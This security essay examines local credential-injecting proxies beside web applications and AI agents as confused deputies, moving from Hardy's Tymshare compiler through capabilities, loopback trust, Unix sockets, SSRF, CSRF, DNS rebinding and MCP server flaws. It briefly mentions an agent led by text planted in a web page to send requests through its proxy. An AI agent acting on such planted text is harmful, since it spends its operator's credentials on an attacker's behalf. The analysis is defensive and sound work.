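# Local credential-injecting proxies as confused deputies for the workloads they serve

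## Why a helper process holds the credential

A local credential-injecting proxy runs on the same machine as another program, holds a secret for it, such as a password, API key or access token, and adds the secret to the program's network requests. The program never has a copy. Operators of cloud software run these proxies beside web applications, and developers of AI agents now run them beside agents, in some designs giving the agent a worthless placeholder to send in place of the credential. This arrangement protects the secret if an attacker takes over the program. It can also make the proxy a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something for someone who has no right to have it done.

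A workload is the program that a proxy serves, together with all the code that program loads. A caller is any process that connects to the proxy. The caller is often the workload, but it can be another process.

### Bearer tokens and where they leak

Most of the secrets that these proxies hold are bearer tokens or behave like them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as possession of a private key. A web client normally sends the token in a request header, as "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the token, and the server grants the request if the token is valid, has not expired and covers the requested resource.

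Jones and Hardt say the primary security consideration is keeping such tokens from unauthorized parties, and their more specific advice follows from this. If a client puts a token in a web address, the token ends up in browser histories and server logs. A token stored in a cookie may be sent unencrypted. A client that fails to check a server's certificate may send its token to an impostor.

Those leaks happen in transit, but the token also has to be stored somewhere while the program runs, and each of the usual places is exposed. Any library the program loads can read its memory, and a crash may write that memory to disk. Any process whose account has permission can read a file, and people copy files into backups and code repositories. Environment variables are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts, and by default they are passed on to every program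 it launches. ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning jobs, gives the example of an AI agent that can run shell commands. The agent reads a token from the variable WIKI_TOKEN and puts it into a web address, which leaves the token in the access log of someone else's server. This triggers no alarm because the agent used the same shell that it uses for its ordinary work.

Large organisations have this problem in many places. HashiCorp's *What is Vault?* describes passwords and API keys stored in plain text across source code and configuration files, which makes it hard to know who has access to what. The company's remedy is Vault, a server that keeps an organisation's secrets encrypted and can generate new ones on demand, such as a temporary database login. A client proves its identity to Vault and receives a token. The policy attached to the token lists paths in Vault and the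 operations the client may perform on each.

Vault gathers the secrets in one place, but the workload now needs a Vault token, which is as easy to steal as the secrets were. The workload also needs code to get the token. A sample program in HashiCorp's *Vault agent and Vault proxy* reads a temporary token from a file and exchanges it for one half of a login. It takes the other half from an environment variable, logs in, and holds the resulting token in memory. Only then can it read the secret it needs. Even a program that does all this properly has sensitive values in a file, in its environment and in its memory. It must also renew the token or log in again when the token expires. A company with many applications may not have the staff to write and maintain this code for each one, and it usually cannot add the code to a program it bought.

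HashiCorp therefore supplies two helpers, Vault Agent and Vault Proxy, which log in, renew the token and deal with Vault for the application. HashiCorp gives easier adoption as the first reason for them, well ahead of secrecy. This explains a lot about the defaults, since Vault Proxy exists partly so that a program can use Vault without logging in itself.

### Containers, pods and the loopback address

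The workload should be able to reach a helper of this kind, and as far as possible nothing else should. Operators usually arrange this with containers. A container is one or a few programs that the operating system isolates, giving them their own files, process list and network address, although they share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as one or more containers "with shared storage and network resources". The containers in a pod share an IP address and a set of port numbers, and a container in another pod has a different address.

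Traffic sent to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", never leaves the machine. Inside a pod, the pod counts as the machine, so when one container listens on port 8100 of that address, every container in the pod can connect to it. Such a port is called a local listener. A container in another pod that connects to 127.0.0.1 reaches only its own pod. A Unix socket, which programs on the same machine open by file path instead of port number, can serve the same purpose as a local listener.

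In a pod, the helper usually runs as a sidecar, which Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* defines as a secondary container that runs beside the main one and adds a service such as logging or security without changing the application's code. In an overview of common patterns, Kubernetes (2025) uses the name "ambassador" for a container that sends network requests on the application's behalf and handles tasks such as encryption. The overview also advises operators to consider a library inside the application first, since every extra container uses resources, may add delay and makes faults harder to trace. But a library runs in the application's memory, so a credential it holds is in that memory too.

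Envoy is an open-source network proxy that runs as a separate process beside each application server. The application sends and receives messages through localhost. Because Envoy is separate, it works with applications in any language, and operators can upgrade it without rebuilding the applications.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, a sidecar always shares the main container's network, but the two share files only if the operator sets up a common volume. By default, then, the application cannot read a credential on the sidecar's own disk, but it and every other container in the pod can connect to any port the sidecar opens on the loopback address.

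### One request from start to finish

HashiCorp's *Vault Agent and Vault Proxy quick start* walks the reader through a complete exchange. The Vault server runs in HashiCorp's cloud, while the proxy and the program that calls it run on the reader's machine. The reader stores a record for an invented customer, ACME Inc., in Vault and then starts Vault Proxy. The proxy's configuration file specifies where the proxy's login is stored, opens a local listener at 127.0.0.1:8100, and turns on the setting that adds the proxy's token to incoming requests.

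1. In a second terminal window the reader runs curl, a command-line program that sends web requests, and points it at the record's path on 127.0.0.1:8100. The request has no token in it. Later the reader repeats the command with a flag that prints the outgoing request, and the printout has only the path, the host, the version of curl and a line accepting any format in reply.
2. Vault Proxy receives the request and adds a token. Under this setting, according to HashiCorp's *Use Vault Proxy as an API proxy*, a request that arrives with a token keeps it. A request without one gets the auto-auth token, which the proxy obtains and renews by logging in to Vault on its own.
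3. The proxy sends the request on to the Vault server, which checks the policy behind the token and returns the record.
4. The proxy passes the record back to curl, which prints ACME's contact address, customer number, region and so on.

Nobody had registered curl with the proxy. It got the record because it ran on the same machine as the proxy and the reader typed the right port number. The request that reached Vault carried only the identity of the proxy's token, so an audit log on the server would attribute the read to that token, with no record of curl.

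Envoy can do the same for web services in general. Its credential injector adds an Authorization header to outgoing requests, using either a fixed secret or a token it fetches from a login server. Envoy's documentation page, *Credential injector*, states that the identity of the inserted credential counts as the identity of the workload behind the proxy, and that the injector does not authenticate end users. If the workload is a web shop, the remote service receives the same identity for every customer, and only the shop's own code keeps their requests apart.

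### Copying the secret and using it

A proxy like this can stop people from copying the secret and can limit what they do with it, but achieving the first goal does not achieve the second. Similarly, an office manager might keep the company's credit card in a locked drawer and place orders for anyone who calls her extension. Nobody else learns the card number, but a visitor can still call from the meeting room and have her order a television, and the shop receives a valid order from the company.

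Protecting the credential from theft is worthwhile on its own. A thief with a copy of a token can use it from any machine, even after the operator has cleaned up the program that leaked it. An attacker who has taken over a workload behind a proxy can use the credential only while they can reach the proxy, where the operator could log or refuse each request. This ability to use a credential without holding it is borrowed authority. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests this kind of proxy for its coding agent and sums up the result fairly: "The agent can make API calls, but it never sees the credential itself." Hiding the credential protects it from theft, and the agent's ability to make API calls is borrowed authority, which a working agent is meant to have.

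Short token lifetimes and revocation are standard remedies for stolen tokens, but they do little to stop a caller from misusing a token through the proxy. Jones and Hardt recommend tokens that last an hour or less, so that a leaked copy soon expires. If the proxy renews its token automatically, however, the caller keeps its access. HashiCorp's quick start shows what happens after revocation, as a demonstration of reliability. The proxy writes a copy of its token to a file, and the reader revokes that token. The next curl request fails, but the proxy then logs in again and gets a new token, and the same curl command returns the record as before. Revocation would have permanently disabled a copy of the old token stolen from the file, but the caller on port 8100 lost only one request.

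The credential's permissions do limit what a borrower can do. In the first part of the quick start, the proxy uses the reader's own administrator token, which has a policy called "hcp-root", so curl could also have sent administrative commands through the same port. (HashiCorp uses this login for convenience and tells readers to choose another method in production.) Later the proxy logs in under a role whose policy allows reading and listing under the path "secret/", so a caller can read every secret there but can't overwrite any. Jones and Hardt advise issuers to restrict each token to a certain scope and to certain servers, which limits borrowers as well as thieves.

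Narrowing the credential's permissions, however, narrows them for every process that uses the proxy. If the application has to read the customer records, the proxy's token has to allow it, and then curl can read them too, as can a malicious library inside the application. Envoy's *Generic Credential (proto)*, the reference page for the fixed-secret version of the injector, limits it to deployments "where both the downstream and upstream are trusted", downstream being whatever connects to the proxy and upstream the service that receives the request. The page gives this as a general caution about an extension with little production use and reports no particular flaw, but the condition fits any proxy that adds its credential to every request it receives. The design is sound if every process that can connect can be trusted with all the access the credential grants. Otherwise, the operator also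 has to decide which processes may use the proxy and for which requests, because hiding the secret restricts neither.

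## What a confused deputy is, and when a local proxy is one

The problem of deciding who may use a helper program's permissions, and for what, is older than credential-injecting proxies. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes it using an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and kept them in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, Tymshare's programmers gave it a home files license, which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

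The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, which stored the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy asks who is to blame, and it is hard to find anyone. The user was allowed to run the compiler and to name an output file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and it was, but nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write to that file.

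Hardy also considers the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the code was written. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files and might get more. Hardy argues that the output code was correct when written and became wrong when someone granted the license. Noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

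### The conditions

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the license. A deputy is a program that acts for others while holding authority of its own. The billing records would have survived if any one of three conditions had not held.

The deputy had authority that the caller lacked. Before the compiler had its license, it could write only to files its user could write to, so the operating system would have refused to open the billing file.

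The caller also chose the file that received the debugging output, which made that output dangerous. No user could redirect the statistics, because the programmers had built the name (SYSX)STAT into the compiler. Alan Karp's one-line definition in Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a thread on a computer-security mailing list, centres on the caller's choice of target: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

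Finally, the deputy's authority applied regardless of the request's purpose. The compiler should have used the license for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. Opening the billing file under the user's authority then failed, as it should. Hardy thought this was a poor fix because some applications needed more than two authorities and the system had permissions other than file access.

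These conditions still leave something out, which shows up in a formal definition from *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026). Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a right r on an object o, such as the right to write to the billing file. Priv(U) is the set of rights that U has. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the right;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
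4. as a consequence, D exercises (o, r).

This definition fits the loss of the billing file, but it also fits every ordinary run of the same compiler. The user can't write to the statistics file but the compiler can, and when the user asks it to compile a program, it writes to that file as a result. That isn't an attack, so the definition needs a clause about what the user was entitled to have the deputy do.

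A user can be entitled to a result without having permission to produce it directly. Karp gives an example in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a later thread on the same list. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. Visitors are still meant to see the page, and they can because the server reads the file and sends them its contents. Mark Miller replies in that thread that a confused deputy is one of many bugs in which someone's actual authority exceeds what was intended.

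A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a caller that the caller was not entitled to have done. Whether this has happened depends on which parties were meant to have separate permissions. Each of these parties is called a principal, and may be a user, an application, or the author of text that ends up in a request.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File access in Unix works this way. A program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program specifying which of its permissions it means to use.

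For a program that calls a credential-injecting proxy, the proxy's credential is ambient authority, as it was for curl in HashiCorp's quick start. The proxy attaches an explicit token to every request it sends to the Vault server, but it uses the same token whoever is asking. In a similar case, Miller and colleagues warn that a person with several distinct keys who tries each one until the door opens can still become a confused deputy, because safety depends on remembering what each key is for. A proxy with one token for all callers doesn't keep track of that at all.

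Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would receive a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass in a capability for the output file. The compiler would use each capability for its intended purpose and would need no file names. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not pass in a capability for it, because they would not have one.

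Unix has something close, the file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file. University lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show how to repair the compiler with it. A small launcher program with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which writes to it. If the launcher can't open the billing file, it has no descriptor to pass.

Miller and colleagues argue for this design in two steps. First, removing ambient authority is necessary, because a program that can't tell its permissions apart can't use each one for its proper purpose. Second, removing it isn't enough, because a careless program can still pick the wrong permission. The stronger property they argue for is that naming a thing always conveys the permission to use it. In Hardy's case, the name came from the user and the permission came from the license. If names and permissions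 can't be separated, a request that names a target brings the caller's own permission with it, and this kind of attack, they write, "simply cannot occur".

Systems based on access control lists can't have the stronger property, because each list is attached to a resource and specifies who may use it, so programs have to refer to the resource by a separate name. Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* (2009) adds that these lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the information needed is lost between messages. A service behind a local proxy has this problem because the only credential it receives is the proxy's token.

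A bearer token provides only part of what a capability does. A Vault token carries permission, but whoever writes the request supplies the path separately, so one party's path can be sent with another party's token.

### What capabilities do not stop

The strongest reply to this argument is a formal one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), built a very small programming language in which blocks of code run one after another, each at some level of authority. Every memory location has an owner, and a block can write to the location only if the block's level is at least the owner's. One block is left blank for the attacker to fill in. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, at least one of two things is true:

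- the location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker puts in the blank;
- the attacker could have written the final value there directly.

Capabilities pass the test on the compiler, because the attacker can't get a reference to a protected location and so can't pass one to the compiler as its output file. They fail the test on other programs. In one, the deputy copies a number from a location the attacker can write to into a protected location, so the attacker chooses what the protected location holds without being able to write there directly. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in text that a web server passes on. In another program, the deputy writes 41 or 42 to the protected location depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets.

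In both programs the deputy holds the right capability, and the attacker names no resource and only influences how the deputy uses that capability. Capabilities rule out every such attack only if privileged code never holds a reference to anything worth attacking, a restriction that Rajani and colleagues say makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They prove that it is sufficient to record who has influenced each value and each branch in the program, and to block any write to a protected location if a less trusted party has influenced the write. This slows programs down and also stops some harmless ones.

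The proof is convincing, but it contradicts *Capability Myths Demolished* less than it might seem to. Miller and colleagues said that capabilities rule out one common type of attack, in which the attacker designates the target, and that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. Rajani and colleagues confirm that capabilities stop the designation attack and that access control stops none of the attacks, including Hardy's. Some of the disagreement is over the term "confused deputy". Karp holds that badly checked input has nothing to do with confused deputies, so on his view SQL injection would be a different fault.

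Two papers take up the same dispute. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026), which studies attacks on blockchain programs, finds that tracking influence is less error-prone than using capabilities. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) accepts that capabilities solve the classic single-call case, but points out that a program working through many steps may hold permissions from several unrelated sources at once.

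In a local proxy, joining the path to the permission would stop a caller from naming someone else's record, but it would not stop an attacker who controls what an authorised program writes into its own record.

### Four cases

If a pod contains one web shop and one proxy, and the proxy's token can read customer records that the shop is supposed to read, the proxy is not a confused deputy, because it gives the shop nothing that anyone meant to withhold. The four-part definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* would still count it as one, because the proxy has a token and the shop does not. The proxy's only job here is to keep the token out of the shop's memory.

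Suppose the token can also delete records, which the shop never needs to do. This excess permission is a mistake in the Vault server's policy, and a narrower policy removes it. The mistake would be just as serious if the shop held the token itself.

Excess permission is easy to mistake for the confused deputy problem because Hardy's case involved both. The compiler needed to write one file, (SYSX)STAT, but its license covered the whole directory. A license for that file alone would have saved the billing records. But a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output and wiped out the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. In many later versions of the story, including the one Miller and colleagues tell, the compiler has permission on the billing file itself because it has to record charges there. The attack still works in that version, even though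 the compiler has no more permission than it needs. Karp says that the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the permissions its job requires, has nothing to do with confused deputies. That seems a little strong, since a narrower license would have reduced the damage, but he is right that it would not have fixed the fault.

Suppose a second program runs behind the same proxy, collecting the shop's log files and sending them to a central store. It needs one password from Vault and does not need customer records, but the proxy's token has to cover the needs of both programs. If the log collector requests a customer record, the proxy adds the token and Vault returns the record. The proxy is a confused deputy here because the log collector chooses the path, and the proxy adds a token with authority the log collector was not meant to have, regardless of which program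 sent the request.

A proxy that never establishes which program has connected is also missing authentication. The two faults often occur together. A recent example is 9router, a program that forwards requests using its operator's credentials for outside providers. In versions before 0.5.2, a remote attacker could reach its interface without logging in and could potentially use those credentials. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing classifies the flaw as missing authentication, "Confused Deputy" and two other authentication weaknesses. Its July 2026 assessment lists no known exploitation.

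A proxy can authenticate its callers and still be a confused deputy. If the operator gives each program a password for the proxy, but the proxy adds the same token for both, the log collector can still read customer records. Hardy's compiler was similar, since the operating system already had the user's own authority available but the compiler had no way to select it. Conversely, a database that answers anyone who connects lacks authentication, but no deputy stands between the caller and the data. If the operator is content for both programs to read everything, they are effectively a single principal and don't need to be kept apart. HashiCorp's shared proxy raises the question of whether the programs using it are a single principal in practice.

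In the third case the attacker is outside the pod. The shop lets sellers import product pictures by entering a web address. An attacker enters the address of the proxy's local listener, followed by the path of a customer record, and the shop's own code fetches the record and shows it. This is called server-side request forgery. The shop is a confused deputy, and its authority comes from its network position, because it can connect to a port that the attacker can't reach. The proxy is a second confused deputy, because it adds its token to a request that the attacker in effect composed.

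Authentication at the proxy would not help, since the connecting process is the one the operator meant to serve. *Beyond Proof of Possession* describes what went wrong in terms of C₀, the set of rights held by whoever originated the request. If a program later in the chain uses a right (o, r) ∉ C₀ because it holds that right itself, the action no longer matches the originator's authority. The attacker's C₀ includes no right to customer records, but the proxy can't determine that from the request it receives. The shop is the last program that can tell the attacker's address from one of its own. An AI agent that sends a request because of text someone planted in a web page puts its proxy in a similar position.

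In the last case, an attacker copies the proxy's token from a file and sends it to Vault from another machine. This is theft, and there is no deputy because no program acts on the attacker's behalf. It is the only one of the four cases that hiding the token guards against.

With Vault, though, a confused deputy can lead to theft, because the data behind the proxy is often credentials. A caller that reads a database password through the proxy never sees the Vault token, but it now has a password it can use wherever the database accepts it.

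### A proxy that works as designed

One could reasonably object that such a proxy isn't confused, because no one tricked it. HashiCorp built and documented the setting that adds the proxy's token, and an operator turned it on. Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as one that someone has "manipulated into wielding its authority inappropriately", and a caller that sends an ordinary request to an open port has hardly manipulated the proxy.

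MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses defines a confused deputy too broadly to settle when a local proxy is one. Its entry, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, covers a product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so that the product itself appears to be the source. Nearly every credential-injecting proxy does this. Cybersecurity Help's *CWE-441*, a summary of the same entry, adds that proxies usually serve a legitimate purpose and that the weakness depends on the software having different privileges from the party making the request. But a credential-injecting proxy always has different privileges from its callers, which is why people install one. By these criteria, even a proxy whose only caller is the shop, alone in its pod, would be a confused deputy.

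Rajani and colleagues met the same difficulty in their compiler. A longer source program costs more to compile, so a user legitimately affects the billing file, but their first definition counted this as an attack. They therefore let the programmer mark a block of code as endorsed, meaning that it acts on another party's behalf on purpose, and exempted endorsed blocks from the test. The objection amounts to saying that the operator endorsed the proxy by turning the setting on.

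That argument holds for the shop alone in its pod, but it is much weaker when the log collector shares the pod. The endorsed block in the compiler only computes a charge from the source code and writes it to the billing file. The user can change the amount but can't write anything else there. An operator who turns on the proxy's setting endorses every request the token allows, from every process that can connect, including any added later. The endorsement was real if the operator knew which processes could connect and wanted them all to have that access. If the operator had only the shop in mind, it didn't extend to the log collector.

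A proxy can be a confused deputy even when it works as designed, as Hardy's compiler was. The compiler wrote debugging output to the file the user named, and Hardy says the code that did this "cannot be blamed".

The answer affects who has to fix the problem. If the proxy is at fault as shipped, its maker has to release a new version, as 9router's did. If the fault is in how an operator has deployed it, updating the proxy won't help, and the operator has to give the programs separate proxies with separate tokens or make the proxy treat them differently. The answer also affects what a security report should describe. The maker can fairly close a report that the proxy adds a token to unauthenticated requests, because that is a feature. If the report is that the log collector can read customer records, it describes a fault that someone at the company running the shop has to fix.

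Whether a proxy is a confused deputy therefore depends more on its deployment than on the product. A harmless proxy can become one when someone adds a second container to the pod, even if its configuration file stays the same. Similarly, the Tymshare compiler's code for writing output went wrong when someone granted the compiler a license.

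## What a local listener knows about its caller

The proxy in the web shop's pod gives customer records to the log collector because it can't tell the collector's requests from the shop's. Many helper programs don't try to distinguish their callers and treat a connection from the same machine as proof that the right program is asking.

There are sensible reasons not to require a password from callers. Other machines can't connect directly to a loopback port, and on a laptop with one user or in a pod with one application, almost everything that can connect is supposed to. A password would also bring back part of the problem the proxy solves, because the workload would again have a secret to store. That secret would be less valuable than the original because it would work only at the local port. Some AI agent designs do use one, in the form of a token that lasts for a single run.

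Some vendors state outright that they trust local callers. A node in TIBCO's streaming software treats certain hosts as trusted, and *Trusted Hosts* states that the machine the node runs on "is always trusted by default". TIBCO adds that this trust is only as sound as the operating system's access control and auditing. Whoever controls which programs run on the machine therefore decides which callers are trusted.

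Encrypting the connection with ordinary TLS doesn't identify the caller, because it proves only the server's identity to the client. In *Vault Agent*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, an operator wants the agent to accept only local requests and to keep using TLS. One reply says that TLS makes no sense on the loopback address, because anyone on the machine can ask the agent for the data. The reply is right about ordinary TLS, but TLS can also identify the client by a certificate. The workload then has a private key to protect.

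### TCP ports

When a program connects to a TCP port, the operating system gives the listener the caller's address and port number. Over loopback, the caller's address is normally 127.0.0.1, and its port is usually a temporary one chosen for that connection. Neither identifies the user, the program or the container. The listener also receives the request, but the caller writes everything in it. The request in HashiCorp's quick start included a curl version, but any other program could have sent the same line.

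A helper could look up the caller's temporary port in the operating system's table of open connections, which on Linux also lists the user account that owns each one. Web server software doesn't normally do this lookup. In a pod, the helper usually couldn't trace the connection to a program, because each container has its own process list.

A loopback port has no owner or permissions. On an ordinary machine, any process under any account can connect to it, including another user's process on a shared server. In a pod, any container can connect.

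A connection from the loopback address can also carry a request that originated elsewhere. Istio, an open-source system, runs an Envoy proxy beside each application in a cluster and routes traffic between applications through these proxies. According to Istio, some applications expose an admin interface only on the loopback address to keep other pods out. Before version 1.10, Istio's proxy accepted traffic at the pod's external address and forwarded it to the loopback address. Requests from other pods therefore reached these interfaces over connections from the proxy in the application's own pod.

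Istio 1.10 ended this by passing the traffic to the pod's outside address. Istio expected that some users depended on the old behaviour "intentionally or accidentally", and added a command that lists the affected pods before an upgrade. Operators can still configure Istio to send traffic from other pods to a loopback port. An application that relies on the loopback address for security therefore depends on the configuration of every program that relays traffic to it.

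### Localhost access to Istio's control plane

A flaw in Istio shows how much a server can give away when it trusts a connection because it is local. Istiod, Istio's control plane, configures the proxies and often issues the certificates that workloads use to prove their identity to one another. Istio's *Security Model* describes istiod as a highly privileged component, like the Kubernetes API server at the centre of a cluster.

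In advisory GHSA-6c6p-h79f-g6p4, Istio disclosed that a user with localhost access to Istiod could impersonate any workload identity in the mesh of applications that Istio connects. The only fix was to upgrade to version 1.15.3, released on 27 October 2022. The bulletin from Istio (2022) lists only version 1.15.2 as affected, while the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-39388 Detail* lists every 1.15 release before 1.15.3.

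This went further than borrowing a proxy's one token, because a caller at Istiod could take the identity of any application, including those on other machines.

The advisory doesn't explain the cause, but the release notes for Istio 1.15.3 contain a possible clue. A component of Istiod reads a caller's identity from the XFCC request header, which a proxy can use to pass on the identity of a client it has already checked. Version 1.15.3 changed the default addresses from which Istiod accepts this header. Under the old default, the component rejected requests from any address except loopback. If that was the cause, Istiod accepted whatever identity a local caller wrote in the header. The notes don't mention the impersonation flaw, so this is an inference.

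Istio rated the flaw's severity 7.6 out of 10, or high, while *CVE-2022-39388* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as 3.5, or low. The practical risk depends on who can get localhost access, and Istio says that operators are most at risk if users can reach the machine where Istiod runs. That can include people who never log in to the machine, since Kubernetes port forwarding can connect an authorised user's own computer to a port inside a pod.

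### Unix sockets

A Unix socket gives the listener more information about its caller. Most Unix sockets have a path in the file system, and according to the Linux manual page *unix(7)*, a process needs write permission on the socket file to connect to an ordinary stream socket. It also needs access to the directory that contains the file. If the shop and the log collector run under different accounts, the operator can let the shop's account connect and keep the log collector out. Vault's own server supports this through settings for the socket's owner, group and access permissions, which HashiCorp's *unix listener* documents.

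In a pod, the operator also has to share the socket's directory between containers. A log collector without that directory cannot reach the socket, whichever account it runs as.

These protections are easy to lose. A new socket file gets every permission except those that the creating process's umask removes. A common umask leaves only the owner with write permission, but a looser one can let every account connect. Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes, once had a socket that was open to everyone in this way. The manual also says that some older systems ignore permissions on sockets, so portable programs shouldn't rely on them. Linux also has abstract sockets, which have a name but no file, and permissions have no effect on them. Any process in the listener's network namespace can connect, including every container in the same pod.

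A listener on a Unix socket of either type can also get the caller's process ID, user and group from the kernel, through the SO_PEERCRED option. The caller can't simply make these up, as it can a line in a web request. According to the manual, the option works only for Unix sockets, so a TCP listener has no equivalent. On machines that use SELinux, which assigns security labels to programs, a Unix socket listener can also get the caller's label, which may distinguish two programs that run under the same account.

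The kernel's report has limits, especially between containers. Many containers run their programs as root, so callers in different containers may all appear as user 0. The process ID is useful only if the listener can see the caller's process list, which a sidecar can't do by default.

The report also describes the process that opened the connection, as it was when it connected. One process can pass an open connection to another over a Unix socket, just as the launcher in the previous section passed an open file to the compiler. When the second process sends requests, the listener still gets the first one's details. This is useful if the first process meant to share its access, but the listener can't tell whether it did.

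Neither file permissions nor the kernel's report can distinguish between two pieces of code in one process. If the shop loads a malicious image-resizing library, the library runs with the shop's process ID, user, group and label. It can open any socket that the shop can open and write to any connection the shop has already made. The kernel correctly reports the shop as the caller. To separate the library from the rest of the shop, the developer would have to run it as a separate process under another account.

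### Callers from outside the machine

Someone with no access to the machine can still get a program on it to connect for them. They can do this in several ways, each requiring a different check.

The picture import in the previous section is a case of server-side request forgery. MITRE's *CWE-918* defines this as a server fetching a web address received from someone else without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes where it should. MITRE rates the weakness as often prevalent in AI software. One of its examples is a framework for building language-model applications, where planted text could make the service fetch any address.

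Identifying the caller doesn't help the listener when an attacker chooses the address that a legitimate workload fetches, because the request does come from that workload. Even the kernel's report of the calling process would identify the right one, though an ordinary web address can't point to a Unix socket. The listener can require something that a plain fetch would leave out, such as an extra header, and Vault's helpers can optionally check for one named X-Vault-Request. This works if the attacker controls only the address. MITRE notes that some fetching programs accept other protocols that may give an attacker more control over the request's contents. An attacker who can add the header will pass the check.

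Most of the checking therefore has to happen in the program that fetches the address. MITRE recommends a list of permitted destinations. For programs that must fetch from anywhere, it suggests blocking private addresses, but rates this as only moderately effective because attackers often get around such blocks. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, adds that the program must check redirects too, since a permitted address can send it to a forbidden one. It also advises against running services that fetch addresses next to sensitive internal services. A sidecar that holds credentials for such a service goes against that advice.

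In cross-site request forgery, as MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* describes it, a malicious site causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login cookie, and the server takes the request for the visitor's own. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a background article for a protection in the Go programming language, calls this a confused deputy attack and defines it more broadly, so that the browser's ambient authority may come from "the user's cookies or network position". A browser on a developer's laptop that also runs a credential-injecting proxy has such a network position. An external page may be able to make the browser send a request to the loopback port, and the proxy would add its token.

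Browsers normally prevent a page from reading another site's reply, so the main danger is a request that changes or deletes something. Cookie restrictions, a common defence for websites, don't help here because the proxy doesn't use cookies.

The listener can detect these requests because browsers label them. The Origin header names the site a request came from. The Sec-Fetch-Site header, which all major browsers have supported since 2023, indicates whether that site is the same as the target. *Cross-Site Request Forgery* recommends refusing requests from other sites, except for types that shouldn't change anything, such as GET. A listener that makes changes in response to GET requests would need a stricter rule. Alternatively, the listener can require a custom header, which browsers by default don't let a page send to another site.

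The recommended procedure allows a request that has neither label, because such a request can't have come from a modern browser. That is correct for keeping out other people's web pages, but the check doesn't identify the caller, so curl, the log collector and a malicious library all pass.

DNS rebinding gets around those browser checks. DNS is the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. After a visitor's browser has loaded a page from a malicious site, the site's owner changes the address behind its name to a local one. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-66414* explains that browsers separate sites by name, not by address. The browser therefore treats the local listener as part of the malicious site and lets the page read its replies. When the listener is a proxy in front of a store of secrets, this is much worse than letting the page send requests without seeing the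 replies.

The Origin header no longer shows that the request came from a malicious site, because it matches the hostname in the request's URL. Browsers send Sec-Fetch-Site only to HTTPS addresses and localhost, so it is missing from unencrypted requests to the malicious site's name. Requiring a particular header doesn't help either, because a page can add headers to requests to its own site. But the browser still puts the malicious site's name in the Host header, where a legitimate local caller would put "localhost" or "127.0.0.1". The listener has to check that header against a list of expected names and refuse any request that doesn't match.

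Recent flaws in software for AI agents suggest that few developers would think of this check unprompted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, and developers often run MCP servers on their own computers. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), the official TypeScript toolkit for building these servers left protection against DNS rebinding off by default until version 1.24.0. Developers who ran an unauthenticated server on localhost without turning the protection on were exposed to malicious websites. The Python toolkit had a similar flaw. According to GitLab's advisory database, it now turns the protection on by default for servers created the usual way on 127.0.0.1 or localhost. The flaw did not affect servers that communicate with their client through standard input and output, which opens no port.

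Another MCP server gained a setting for permitted hosts in 2026, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* explains that the setting accepts every host by default so that existing installations keep working. The server prints a warning at startup, but an operator who misses it is no better protected than before.

### What a log can record

A request log can identify the caller only as far as the listener can. The table compares listener types on Linux.

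| Listener | Who can connect | What it learns about the caller | What a log can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP port on a machine's loopback address | Any process under any account; outsiders through a local program or browser | A loopback address and a temporary port | Time, request, address and port |
| TCP port on a pod's loopback address | Any process in any container of the pod; outsiders through one of those | The same, with no sign of which container | The same |
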